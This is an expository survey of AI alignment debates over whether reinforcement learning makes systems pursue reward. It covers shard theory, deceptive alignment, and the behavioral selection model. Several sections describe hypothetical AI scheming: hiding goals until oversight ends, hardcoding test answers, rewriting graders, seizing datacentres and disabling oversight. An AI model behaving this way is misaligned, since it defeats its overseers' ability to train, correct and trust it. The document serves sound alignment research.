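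The alignment researcher Nate Soares pressed this worry in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He expected training to produce many goals close to the intended one, such as glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, and being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asked why the robot would have these goals "rather than" the intended one, and not in addition to it. Turner agreed that getting the diamond-shard to form properly was hard and that this was one of the main ways his story could fail. He regarded it as a research question because he thought simple interventions would plausibly solve it.

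Turner's story also depends on the diamond-shard surviving once the robot learns about labels. By then, he argues, a robot that cares about diamonds can predict that chasing mislabelled rewards would change its values and lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids those rewards. Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a model for AI, thought this could happen if reward and task completion agreed in the first few examples. But he found it hard to predict whether a system would then want to complete the task, get the reward, or both. Lukas Finnveden replied that the story is less plausible if small mismatches occur all the time, because the system could then almost always do slightly better by working out which action its judges will score highest. The argument works best when the system doesn't encounter large errors early on, but it would encounter Wentworth's everyday fakes early.

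### People as evidence

Much of the support for shard theory comes from humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose brain produces reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and the person ends up caring about the friend. Hardly anyone ends up caring mainly about the reward circuit, even though it was active every time those thoughts were strengthened.

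In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang reports that Pope tentatively attributed 60% of the evidence about how goals relate to training signals to human learning, and another 36% to a group of sources in which current machine learning was only a small part. Lang agreed that more people should study how humans get their values, but expected a general theory of learning, together with targeted experiments on networks, to become the larger source of evidence. He also tentatively accepted that people learn most of their complex values during their lives, since they care about things, such as old photographs, that didn't exist while the brain was evolving.

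Christiano doubted that human learning is only reinforcement. He thought the comparison was weak evidence because the brain's other processes seem to have a massive effect on what people want. His examples were wanting one's children to succeed and fearing death, which didn't seem to him to fit the theory that all desires come from reward. If evolution supplied such desires some other way, people's indifference to their reward circuits is weak evidence about a network that learns only from reward. Turner's robot also learns by prediction and imitation, but neither is much like a built-in fear of death.

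Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives them from each person's history of rewards. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to particular cues, but it leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make learned values less tied to the situations where they formed.

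Turner's pizza example also poses a problem for his argument. In a footnote he asks whether people would rather have the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, and guesses that most would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. If pleasure were the same as reward, that choice would fit his definition of a reward optimizer. Turner doesn't think they are the same, but says he doesn't know how they are related in the brain. He takes the example to show that people are usually weakly motivated by experiences as such.

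Drug addiction is the most obvious case of people pursuing something that acts directly on the reward system. Turner argues that it supports his view, since a person's learning algorithm doesn't force them to try cocaine, however rewarding it would be. People can also see that indulging a vice strengthens the urge to do it again, and they avoided vices for this reason long before anyone knew about reward circuits. Turner would keep the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

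Addiction fits the mechanism Turner describes fairly well. The drug strengthens whatever led to taking it, and the addict comes to want that drug rather than reward from any source. But the drug can overwhelm values formed years earlier, which the diamond-shard is supposed to resist. Turner accepts that some people strongly value the reward itself and calls this the strongest evidence he knows of that AI systems could do the same. He concludes that such systems are possible but that we shouldn't expect them by default.

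### Criticisms and revisions

In December 2022, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan divided shard theory into nine claims. He sympathised with many of its intuitions and praised its ambition, but had reservations about all nine. He complained that shard theorists had no precise definition of a shard, and he didn't know how to identify one in a neural network or even in himself. Unless researchers can identify shards, they will find it hard to predict which one a reward will strengthen, and can easily pick one to fit the result afterwards.

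Chan partly agreed with Wentworth and Christiano about reward itself. He argued that as trainers use a wider range of tasks, fewer features remain perfectly correlated with reward. "Go to shiny things" may work in a room full of diamonds, but it is useless for writing code. Training should therefore favour strategies that directly use a representation of the reward. Chan liked an analogy from the researcher Rohin Shah, in which the assumption that systems pursue reward is like Newtonian mechanics and Turner's view is like general relativity. Newtonian mechanics is wrong in important ways but works as a first approximation in most situations.

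Chan also doubted that trainers could reliably choose a system's final values by choosing its rewards. He pointed to small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, by combining waves of a few frequencies. Four networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up using different frequencies. Three used four frequencies and the other used three. But the frequencies are a method of adding, not a goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about values.

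Lang, who wrote his appraisal without reading Chan's, agreed with Turner that the whole training process matters and not just the reward, but he described a way for a system to become reward-seeking. Some training methods give a bonus for trying new things. A capable system with a strong bonus might learn where its reward is stored, become curious about setting it to a high value, and do so. The enormous reward would then strengthen whatever led the system to do this. Lang's story requires eight conditions to hold together, but he found each one reasonable. It avoids Turner's argument about the button because the system presses it out of curiosity, without having wanted reward beforehand.

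Lang also found it difficult to get falsifiable predictions out of shard theory for policy gradients, and mentioned that Turner himself said calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake. Ngo had changed his mind about reward in a similar way some time before Turner did, but he told Turner that the point was stated far too strongly and that fewer people were mistaken about reward than Turner believed.

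When Filan (2023) interviewed Pope that June, Pope still presented shard theory as a perspective built on what AI training has in common with learning during a human life. In September 2023, Turner narrowed his claim with a note that *Reward is not the optimization target* is about model-free policy gradients, which learn from rewarded actions without using a model of the world to plan. Some other algorithms, such as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, explicitly search for actions predicted to lead to high value. Turner also wrote in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations reward can act on, and that he hadn't yet tried to analyse that case.

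## The case that learning order and prior plausibility decide

Wentworth asks which concept best matches the rewards, and Turner asks which concepts were active when the rewards arrived. Sometimes neither question has a single answer, because several goals match the rewards equally well and are active in the same episodes. The main tie-breakers other researchers have considered are the order in which a network learns things and how plausible a goal is before any reward arrives. A goal might be more plausible, for example, because the network can represent it easily.

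### A coin at the end of the level

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a gold coin. Researchers trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the system learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

The formula for a single choice shows why more training of this kind wouldn't have helped. Let $f_c$ be 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, and let $f_r$, for the concept "go right", always be 1. With pulls $w_c$ and $w_r$, the system goes right with probability

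$$p = \sigma(w_c f_c + w_r f_r).$$

While the coin stays on the right, $f_c = f_r = 1$, so every update changes both pulls by the same amount. Their sum grows while the difference between them stays constant.

Suppose "coin" starts with a pull of 0.1 and "go right" with 0.5, and training continues until the system goes right 99% of the time. The total pull must then be about 4.6, so each concept gains about 2.0 and they finish at 2.1 and 2.5. If the coin is then placed on the left, the concepts pull in opposite directions and the system goes right with probability $\sigma(2.5 - 2.1) \approx 0.60$. If the starting pulls were swapped, that probability would be 0.40, even with identical rewards. If the trainer forgets to reward one coin in ten, both pulls grow more slowly by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

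"Go right" may also be easier for the network to represent than a small picture of a coin. If the activity of "go right" is 2 instead of 1, each update changes its pull by twice as much, and the pull is then multiplied by 2 in the decision, so its effect grows four times as fast as that of "coin". With the same starting effects of 0.1 and 0.5, the system would go right with probability 0.94 when the coin is on the left.

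Trainers could break this tie by moving the coin during training, but only if they think to do so. In Hubinger's other example, networks learn to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the shapes swap colours, the networks always classify by colour, though shape fitted the training data just as well. Luck can't explain such a consistent result, so it presumably comes from how these networks learn.

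### Whether reward is a hard goal to learn

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo argues that reward itself is a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and only loosely related to what a policy observes. A system in training may receive video or text as input, but it usually doesn't receive the reward. Ngo compares reward to genes, which people find harder to care about than the children they can see.

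He grants that a system might come to want reward if training went on for long enough. He thinks that by then AI systems would already be far more capable than people, and would have either killed everyone or solved the alignment problem. He is therefore more interested in which goals a system learns first than in where training would eventually lead.

Another participant pointed out that when a system makes a decision, the reward for that decision doesn't exist yet. Thoughts such as "the finish line is straight ahead" and "my opponent is in check" are available then, so the system can act on them and the reward can strengthen them. The participant thought reward would most easily become the main goal if a network learned to act on accurate predictions of reward before it learned to act on anything else. A system that already had the goal of reaching the finish line would have no reason to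 drop it when it later learned to predict reward.

Christiano objected that Ngo had mostly asserted, rather than argued, that reward is an unnatural concept. Training data is all that a system observes, and Christiano saw reward as another kind of data with a similarly central role. Some training methods even teach a system to predict its reward. That prediction could become the concept that steers behaviour, but only if the policy has access to it. In designs that keep the predictor in a separate network, the policy may know much less about reward than the predictor does.

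He also rejected the comparison with genes, because nobody understood genes while evolution was shaping human desires, whereas a capable model will understand reward during its training. He suggested comparing the wish to have children during one's life with the wish to leave a legacy after death. People have both, though nobody observes their own legacy. Cotra largely agreed with Christiano and thought there was about a 50% chance that a system would care about some version of reward.

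Ngo also objected that reward has no clear meaning outside training. Turner asked what would count as reward for a system that copied itself to another computer just before its original laboratory blew up. Christiano accepted that such cases are ambiguous, but said that companies already train on random samples of what their deployed systems do. For an ordinary episode, a system can therefore estimate what reward it would get if the company picked that episode for training.

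Ngo then listed versions of reward-seeking that might not lead to a lasting takeover. A system whose goal was the highest possible share of the available reward might rewrite its training process to last a single step, score perfectly and stop. One whose goal was to impress the program scoring it might rewrite that program to give high scores, then stop. Christiano replied that each of these systems still seizes control of something. If people then trained a system not to take over their datacentre, he argued, they would be left with one that seizes power and keeps it. Ngo doubted that a handful of real incidents would have much effect compared with the rest of training, and thought they might teach only narrow rules such as "don't take over datacentres".

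Later in the exchange, Ngo narrowed his claim, saying he had meant to deny that a system would come to want reward for its own sake over the long term. He found it plausible that a system would want reward for its own sake within the current episode, or pursue reward as a means to some other long-term goal. He expected a system's final goals to change slowly, so when it discovers the strategy of maximising reward, it should be easier for it to use that strategy for goals it already has than to adopt reward as a new goal. Similarly, he thought people who made thousands of clones of themselves would more likely do so for some other purpose than to spread their genes. He was open to the possibility that reward would begin as a means and gradually become an end.

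This concedes a lot to Cotra, who mainly predicted that a capable system would do whatever earns reward during training. But the argument about order still holds, because Ngo expects a system to have other goals by the time it understands reward well enough to pursue it. He also thinks those goals are more likely to motivate a grab for power.

He said the remaining disagreement was about how much pressure it takes for training to produce goals that relate only abstractly to the data. He expects concrete goals to form first, while a policy can still improve in many easy ways. Christiano and Cotra both traced much of the dispute to differing intuitions, so their estimates of around 50% are better read as uncertainty than as evidence that AI systems will adopt reward as their goal half the time.

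### What a pretrained network understands before it has goals

In an essay on deceptive alignment, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, David Wheaton used learning order to argue for a more optimistic conclusion. A deceptively aligned system wants something other than what its trainers want, knows it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue its own goal once oversight ends. Wheaton put the chance of this arising by default at less than 1% for the first AI powerful enough to transform society.

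Wheaton argued that such a system must have goals about the world that extend beyond the current episode, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is in training. If it understands the intended goal before it starts pursuing anything, he expects reward to attach its decisions directly to that goal. The system would already have a suitable concept, so building and maintaining a separate proxy would be unnecessary.

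Modern language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives them concepts such as following instructions and behaving ethically. From the first day of reward training, trainers can also tell a model in plain language what they want. But text prediction does little to encourage long-term goals. Training typically scores each predicted word separately, so a model would gain nothing by predicting one word less accurately in order to predict a later one better.

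The model's understanding doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose a model tries to follow instructions within ethical limits but misunderstands some of those limits. It believes it is doing what its trainers want, so it has nothing to hide. When the misunderstanding lowers its reward, the simplest correction is to improve the concept it already acts on. Now suppose the model wants paperclips and has a separate concept of what its trainers want. It can use that concept to please them, and further training will make it better at pleasing them without changing its desire for paperclips. The most important question for Wheaton is therefore whether the model's goal and its concept of what its trainers want are the same concept.

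Turner's robot would also have the intended concept before its first reward. But Wheaton warned that his argument applies only where pretraining data is plentiful, and that robotics may work differently. He also dismissed laboratory examples such as a coin that never moves. He pointed out that a system has no reason to pretend if its proxy matches the intended goal in every training episode. Deception is possible only in episodes where the two goals require different actions, and training can correct the proxy in those episodes.

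One commenter liked the argument about order but thought that in realistic training the reward itself would be wrong, because the people who give feedback have biases and dogmas. They will sometimes reward a model for saying something false or penalise it for telling the truth. Some of these mistakes are predictable, and a model that knows about them from pretraining could base its decisions on "do what gets high ratings from these people" as easily as on "do what these people want".

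Wheaton replied that he was discussing only deceptive alignment and had set aside systems that aim directly at reward. That is a fair limit on his essay, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's argument. A model pretrained on human writing learns the concepts of flattery, prejudice and careless marking along with the concept of being helpful, so learning order can't favour the intended concept over a rival learned at the same time.

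The commenter also asked how good the model's early understanding has to be. A person can want to live justly while leaving open what justice will turn out to require. If that kind of attitude is complicated for a network to represent, the model might adopt a crude early version of the intended goal and keep it. Wheaton thought the model didn't need such an attitude, because it would act on its best current estimate of the goal and training would improve that estimate. This works as long as training keeps exposing the errors and the model doesn't try to protect its current goal.

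Finally, the commenter wondered why children who learn neuroscience early don't spend their lives pursuing activity in their reward circuits. Wheaton answered that gradient descent is a poor model of human learning. People resist attempts to change their values, he said, and sometimes change them quickly after reading a persuasive book. This answers the objection, but it also means Wheaton can't use the human evidence that Pope relies on heavily.

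### Whether the order of learning matters at all

Arguments from learning order assume that what a network learns early in training affects how it turns out. Hubinger calls this high path dependence, in which similar training runs can produce very different networks depending on the route each one takes. Under low path dependence, similar runs all reach essentially the same solution regardless of chance differences early in training.

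Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers gave copies of BERT, an early language model, further training on the same data, some of the resulting networks behaved very differently on new tasks. Reinforcement learning is especially erratic, and the same setup can succeed on one run and fail on another. As evidence for low path dependence, he notes that networks learning arithmetic may perform poorly for a long time and then settle on an exact method. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a particular solution with a probability similar to that of drawing it at random from the networks that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were possible, with a continuum between them.

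The arithmetic results are weaker evidence for low path dependence than they first appear. The four networks Chan described all learned modular addition, but they used different sets of frequencies. Training runs can therefore produce networks that behave identically but differ internally, and their goals might differ in this way too.

If the path does matter, Hubinger expects a worse outcome than Wheaton does. He agrees that a network will probably understand a lot about the world before it has a good version of a complicated intended goal, but he assumes that it is already pursuing crude proxies by then. While most coins are on the right, "go right" earns nearly all the available reward, so refining that goal helps little, while learning more about the world keeps helping. So the network ends up knowing more about what its trainers want than its own goals reflect.

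Training can close this gap by connecting the network's decisions to its knowledge of what the trainers want. Hubinger thinks that connection is difficult to get exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but one that hatches among people may follow a person. Learning more about ducks won't correct this, because the person is still the first thing it saw. Alternatively, training could extend the network's existing proxies into long-term goals. A network whose goal is to collect gold coins forever, and which understands its training, can work out that it should please the trainers now and collect coins later. It then uses everything it knows about their wishes, so further training puts little pressure on its ultimate goal to change.

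Wheaton doubts that gradient descent would take this second route, because each update improves performance only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights. The arithmetic of discounting shows what he has in mind. Suppose oversight will last another $T$ episodes, and the system could make equal progress towards its own goal in each episode before or after that point. If it discounts later episodes by a factor $\gamma$, waiting is worthwhile only when

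$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^t > \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma^T > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With 10,000 episodes left before oversight ends, the discount factor $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.99993 for deception to be worthwhile. Even if each episode after oversight offered a million times as much, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.9986. A system at 0.99 gains nothing from a small step to 0.991, so training would not move it gradually towards deception. But this assumes that a network represents its discount factor as something like a number that training adjusts gradually. A goal such as "get coins" might start out with no time limit, or lose its limit in a single change, and then the argument would be much weaker.

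For language models, Wheaton's order seems more natural, because pretraining gives them a detailed understanding of human wishes and no obvious goals of their own in the world. Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deception, since predicting text is a simple objective. He was more worried about later training on something complicated, such as human approval. Hubinger's order fits a system that learns from reward from the start, as the CoinRun player did.

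For the case where the training path doesn't matter, Hubinger compares goals by how simple they are to specify. A common rule halves a goal's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. A complicated intended goal takes many bits to specify. A deceptive system needs only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out the rest while it runs, so a preference for simplicity favours deception. But the system has to repeat that reasoning every time it acts, which makes it slower, so a preference for speed counts against deception.

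The number of bits needed to specify a goal depends on what the network already contains. "Do what the trainers want" may be long when written out in full but short for a network that already has the concept and only has to refer to it. The same is true of "get high ratings". Wentworth made a similar point when he compared goals to short sentences in a network's internal language.

Hubinger doubted that the reward signal would be easy for a network to refer to. "Reward" could mean the output of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and both are complicated to describe in terms of the world the system acts in. He expected goals about people to be simpler. This agrees with Ngo's view, but neither of them measured how complicated such concepts are inside a network.

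### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris combined the pressure from reward with these other influences in their behavioral selection model. In its causal diagram, a motive leads to actions, whose consequences, such as code that passes its tests, lead to a reward. The reward determines which patterns of thought training strengthens, and those patterns influence the system that the company deploys. To judge how well a motive does under selection, one traces how much the actions it causes increase its own influence on the deployed system.

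The motives that can do equally well by this measure fall into three groups. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence over the deployed system, for its own sake. *Schemers* want that influence as a means to something else, usually long-term power. *Kludges* are combinations of narrower desires for things earlier in the chain.

Suppose a coding system can pass a faulty test by writing the expected answer directly into its program. If this is the best-scoring action and the system has explored enough to find it, it is the recommended action under all three families.

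| Family | Why it writes in the answer during training | What it might do after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | this earns reward | look for new ways to get reward, including ones it never used in training |
| Schemer | high reward helps it survive training | disable oversight or influence how later models turn out |
| Kludge | it wants the output to match the test | repeat familiar tricks, but probably not pursue elaborate new plans |

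No reward for this task can separate the three motives, just as no reward could separate "coin" from "go right" while the coin was always in the same place. Seeing a model cheat on tests therefore tells people less about its goals than they might think. A system that coherently pursues reward is much more worrying than one with a few bad habits, because it may find dangerous new strategies as it becomes more capable.

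In the model, the choice among these families depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, meaning factors other than behaviour that make some motives more likely than others. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since each has a single goal that applies to every task. Mallen has also given a reason to expect fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning so that it seeks reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If it never has occasion to act differently during training, that reasoning is useless and may gradually disappear, leaving a system that seeks reward for its own sake.

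A commenter questioned whether wanting reward simplifies anything. A coding system learns almost nothing about how to write a program from the thought "I should do well on this". If the network must learn nearly all the same skills either way, the general motive simplifies very little, and a kludge is at least as likely. This is a good objection to the argument from simplicity alone. It is weaker where working out what the grader wants is a large part of the task. Mathematical toy models suggest that training on many different tasks could also favour a general motive.

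The priors can also preserve the intended goal. In the coin example, a large enough head start for "coin" would have produced a system that went left when the coin was on the left. But under this model, good behaviour in training does not show that the system has learned the intended goal.

In a 2026 clarification, Mallen said the model is most useful for predicting motives in the short to medium term. He thought that reflection, which the model leaves out, might be the main cause of AI motives. He compared this to human culture, since natural selection among our ancestors explains some of what people want, but a great deal comes from ideas they pass to one another. Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they can stay coherent over long periods, especially if they share memories and continue to learn after deployment. The goal that training favors may then be only the one a system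 has when it is first deployed.

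## Does a rarely active or never rewarded concept receive an update?

Pope and Turner argue that reward can't strengthen what a network never does. Few of their critics reject this outright, but it doesn't settle what happens when a network represents the option of raising its own reward but doesn't take it, takes it once in a thousand episodes, or learns something similar in another task. A policy gradient treats these cases differently.

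### A system that wonders about its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that he knew of no good step-by-step story in which an AI becomes very capable and mainly pursues its reward, and he asked for one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, offered one in the comments. In his story, trainers give the system its reward as an input, alongside its other observations. A curious system wonders what this number is and notices that its own behaviour affects it. Later it asks itself whether trying to increase the number would be good or bad. It may well answer "bad", but a slight change to its weights that made "good" more likely would raise its expected reward, so Dai saw a fairly obvious gradient towards pursuing reward. He thought this outcome was likely enough to take seriously, but not guaranteed.

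Pope replied that a policy gradient doesn't calculate what would happen if the system gave a different answer. If the system never answers "good", he said, there is no gradient in that direction.

Another commenter found this surprising. They thought that if a single weight set how hard the system tries to get reward, the mathematics would plainly give that weight a gradient towards trying harder. They accepted that reward can't strengthen an action the system has never taken, but doubted that this offers much protection, because a system would probably get hooked the first time it considered trying harder.

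Under the formula for a single choice, both can be right. A concept's pull changes whenever the concept is active, even if it had no influence on the decision, which is how "near a wall" gained as much pull as "diamond" earlier. If Dai's system is tidying a shelf because it likes tidying, and the thought "this will raise the number" happens to be active, the reward for tidying strengthens that thought's pull. Ordinary behaviour can therefore update the weight the commenter described. Pope's reply is stronger when the thought is a reason for something the system never does, such as editing the file that stores its reward, because then no episode contains the edit or the large reward that would follow it.

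Another supporter of shard theory objected that the commenter had assumed the conclusion by giving the network such a weight. This person doubted that a new network would contain anything like it, but agreed that reward would probably strengthen it until it had a substantial influence if it did exist. The commenter thought someone might eventually do this on purpose, because a system that cares about reward in general would be useful for learning unfamiliar tasks quickly.

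### The average update and the usual one

The expected gradient is an average over every episode the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The policies described here give every action at least a tiny probability, so an action that would earn more reward contributes to this average even if the system has never taken it. The sampled gradient is an average over the episodes that actually happened. Williams proved that the sampled gradient equals the expected gradient on average, but in a short run the two can differ greatly. Dai and the commenter were describing the expected gradient, and Pope was describing the sampled one.

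Suppose some motive acts in 1 episode in 1,000 and earns 1 extra unit of reward when it does. Its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are the total pull that goes into the sigmoid function. Leaving out the constant that scales every update, the expected change in the log-odds per episode is

$$p(1-p)\times 1 = 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.001.$$

This is small but positive, as the commenter said. But the probability that 100 sampled episodes contain no instance of the motive is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$, so in about nine runs out of ten, the trainers' data contain no evidence that the motive increases reward.

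The log-odds can still move in those runs, in a direction that depends on how well the system's ordinary behaviour scored.

| Reward for ordinary behaviour | Reward when the motive acts | Expected change per episode | Total change over 100 episodes without the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.001 | about −0.1 |
| −1 | 0 | +0.001 | about +0.1 |

The expected change is the same in every row because the motive always earns 1 more than the alternative. In the second row, each success of the ordinary behaviour makes everything else slightly less likely, so the motive's log-odds usually fall even though it would have earned more. A single success of the motive would raise them by about 2, more than making up for this, but most runs of 100 episodes don't include one. Subtracting the usual reward before each update makes the other two rows behave like the first.

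Longer training narrows the gap between the expected and the sampled gradient. If each update in the first row is multiplied by 0.1 and the motive grows at the expected rate, it takes about 10,000 episodes to reach even odds and acts successfully about 80 times along the way. A motive that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about 100,000 episodes but only about 100 successes. The motive's initial rarity therefore has a large effect on the number of episodes needed and little effect on the number of successes.

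Some actions are so unlikely that the expected gradient has no practical meaning. One commenter imagined that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, could exploit a glitch worth a million units of reward by performing 300 precise actions in a row. Even if the program chose each correct action half the time, it would complete the sequence in about 5 of every $10^{91}$ attempts. The expected update is positive, but in practice the program would never find the glitch.

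The commenter added that even endless training might not be enough, because the program becomes less likely to find the glitch by chance as its existing strategies get stronger. For instance, if an action starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode and that chance halves every 1,000 episodes, the program would try the action an average of only about 1.4 times over an infinite run. The chance that it never tries the action is about 24%.

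### The key and the hammer

Sometimes a network never tries an action in one situation but often practises something similar elsewhere. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small text game in which this happens. A player finds a locked chest, a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but in about 5% of chests the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed, so after one failure the player should try the key again. After two failures the hammer is more likely to work, with a 57% chance against about 35% for the key. The game has nine tested rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and usual tool.

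The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million recorded games, which let them control how often the training data showed a player switching tools in time. They then trained the models with GRPO, a policy gradient method in which the model attempts each problem several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. When the recorded players had switched at sensible moments, this reward training made the models more likely to switch at the right time and less likely to switch too early. After two failures, the average probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when switching is premature, it fell from 22% to 10%.

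By contrast, none of 90 runs learned the timely switch when it appeared in 1 of 232 recorded decisions or fewer. The key kept earning rewards, and training cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The motive in the second row of the table fares similarly, but the cause can't be exactly the same, because GRPO does subtract an average reward.

Across 210 runs with different degrees of rarity, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of the nine rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in only 19. In one successful run, its probability of switching on one of the rules rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the alternative tool on that rule during training.

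Shared weights would explain this. Suppose the log-odds of switching on rule $j$ are $g + v_j$, where $g$ is a general tendency to try the other tool after a failure and $v_j$ applies only to that rule. A success on any rule then increases $g$. If the probability of switching on the untried rule starts at 0.001 and practice on the other eight rules adds 9 to $g$, that probability rises to about 0.89. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but haven't looked inside the models to check it.

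Pope's claim holds in a weaker form. Reward can only reinforce something that has succeeded, but that may be a general skill rather than the particular action. A habit of doing whatever the grader will reward could grow in the same way, with small contributions from coding, essay-writing and arithmetic, and then appear in a task where the system had never acted on it. But because the habit is shared across tasks, a penalty in one can weaken it in all of them.

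### How many successes are enough

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the untrained model's probabilities to predict which runs would learn to switch tools. A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches tools and wins, so they calculated the expected number of such groups in each run. One in ten runs learned to switch when that number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

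The number of useful groups explains why larger groups led to less learning when the researchers kept the total at 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, but with groups of 256 only 1 of 10 did. The groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, about 20 of which had a changed lock, so a run could get at most about 20 useful groups. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs learned to switch.

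More training also helped with the switch that none of the 90 runs had found, at 1 in 232 decisions. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that half the runs would need about 40 times the original amount. Splitting a run into several fresh starts made success less likely, because each restart lost the earlier progress.

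The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method. The models had at most 85 million parameters (adjustable weights), the language was artificial, and the researchers tested only one family of algorithms. Training at lower learning rates required two or three times as many successful groups. But the experiment suggests that Dai and Pope would do better to ask how many successes a motive will have before training ends than whether a gradient exists.

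### Rare successes in larger language models

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) examines how training on groups of attempts can miss a rare correct solution. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method half the time, by a rare method 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. A group is harmful if it contains both common successes and failures but no rare success, because it shifts probability towards the common method. About 49% of groups are harmful with two attempts per group, 92% with eight, 53% with 64, and 8% with 256. In very small groups, the attempts often all succeed or all fail, which leaves nothing to compare, while very large groups usually include the rare method. The paper derives this rise and fall in general, and shows that correct solutions missing from a group can become less likely even while the model gets more answers right overall.

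*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after training on automatically checked answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, to see how far the training promotes unlikely choices. With a training method called DAPO, at positions where the two models differed sharply, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens had a probability below 1% before training. With another method, SimpleRL, almost none did. DAPO relaxes the limit on how much one update may raise a token's probability, and without this change it promoted fewer unlikely tokens.

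Reward therefore mostly reinforced choices the model was already fairly likely to make. This is weaker evidence against rare motives than it seems, because a rare plan can consist of common steps. A plan of five steps, each with a 25% probability, appears about once in a thousand attempts. Training could strengthen the whole plan without making any rare token more likely.

When rare behaviour does succeed often enough, it can take over quickly. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) analyses training that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy changes the log-odds of a rare behaviour $a$ against a common one $b$ as follows:

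$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r_a-r_b}{\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $r_a - r_b$ is the difference in reward. If $a$ starts at 1 in 1,000 and its reward is 1 higher than that of $b$, it reaches about 13% with $\beta = 0.2$ and about 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. With a modest change in the penalty, a behaviour that had seemed absent becomes dominant. But this is the best policy for the penalised reward, and like the expected gradient, it can be unattainable if the samples never include $a$. The paper recommends checking whether the original model produces the behaviour when given many more attempts. If it does, reward may have amplified an existing behaviour rather than created a new one.

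### Better exploration, planning and learned values

Trainers have several ways to find useful behaviour that is rare. One participant in the thread under Turner's essay pointed out that half the purpose of a reinforcement-learning algorithm is to explore enough. If a bonus for trying new things makes the motive in the earlier example active in 1 episode in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance of missing it in 100 episodes falls from 90% to 37%. Such a bonus helps much less with a sequence of 300 precise actions, unless it also rewards the intermediate steps.

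Another method is to sample from a modified policy that produces certain kinds of attempts more often, which *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls enriched sampling. If trainers make the motive active in 1 episode in 10 and don't correct for this, the effect is the same as multiplying its reward by 100, and the expected update rises from about 0.001 to about 0.1. If they correct for it by giving each of these successes a hundredth of the weight, the average returns to 0.001, but through frequent small updates instead of an occasional large one. The paper also reports an experiment in which a small language model learned mathematics from problems it seldom solved. When its few successes came from a handful of problems, ordinary training collapsed towards them, and enriched sampling helped.

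Trainers can also change how much a rare success affects the update. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to increase the logarithm of its chance of beating a randomly chosen reward threshold, instead of its average reward. If a motive that acts 1 time in 1,000 is the only way to earn any reward, this objective makes the motive's expected update about 1,000 times larger. The paper found that learning more from rare high scores helped systems avoid poor solutions in mazes, computer interfaces and code. The method strengthens the update for an unwanted motive just as much, but the motive still has to act at least once.

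Planning is a bigger change because a planner can pick an action it has never taken. In a reply under his essay, Turner imagined an agent that has earned 1 unit of reward for each raspberry it reached. A blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. Turner argued that a smart agent could foresee that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries and lead it to eat fewer raspberries in future, so it would stay out of the maze. Since the agent would never reach the blueberry, the expected update towards it would be zero.

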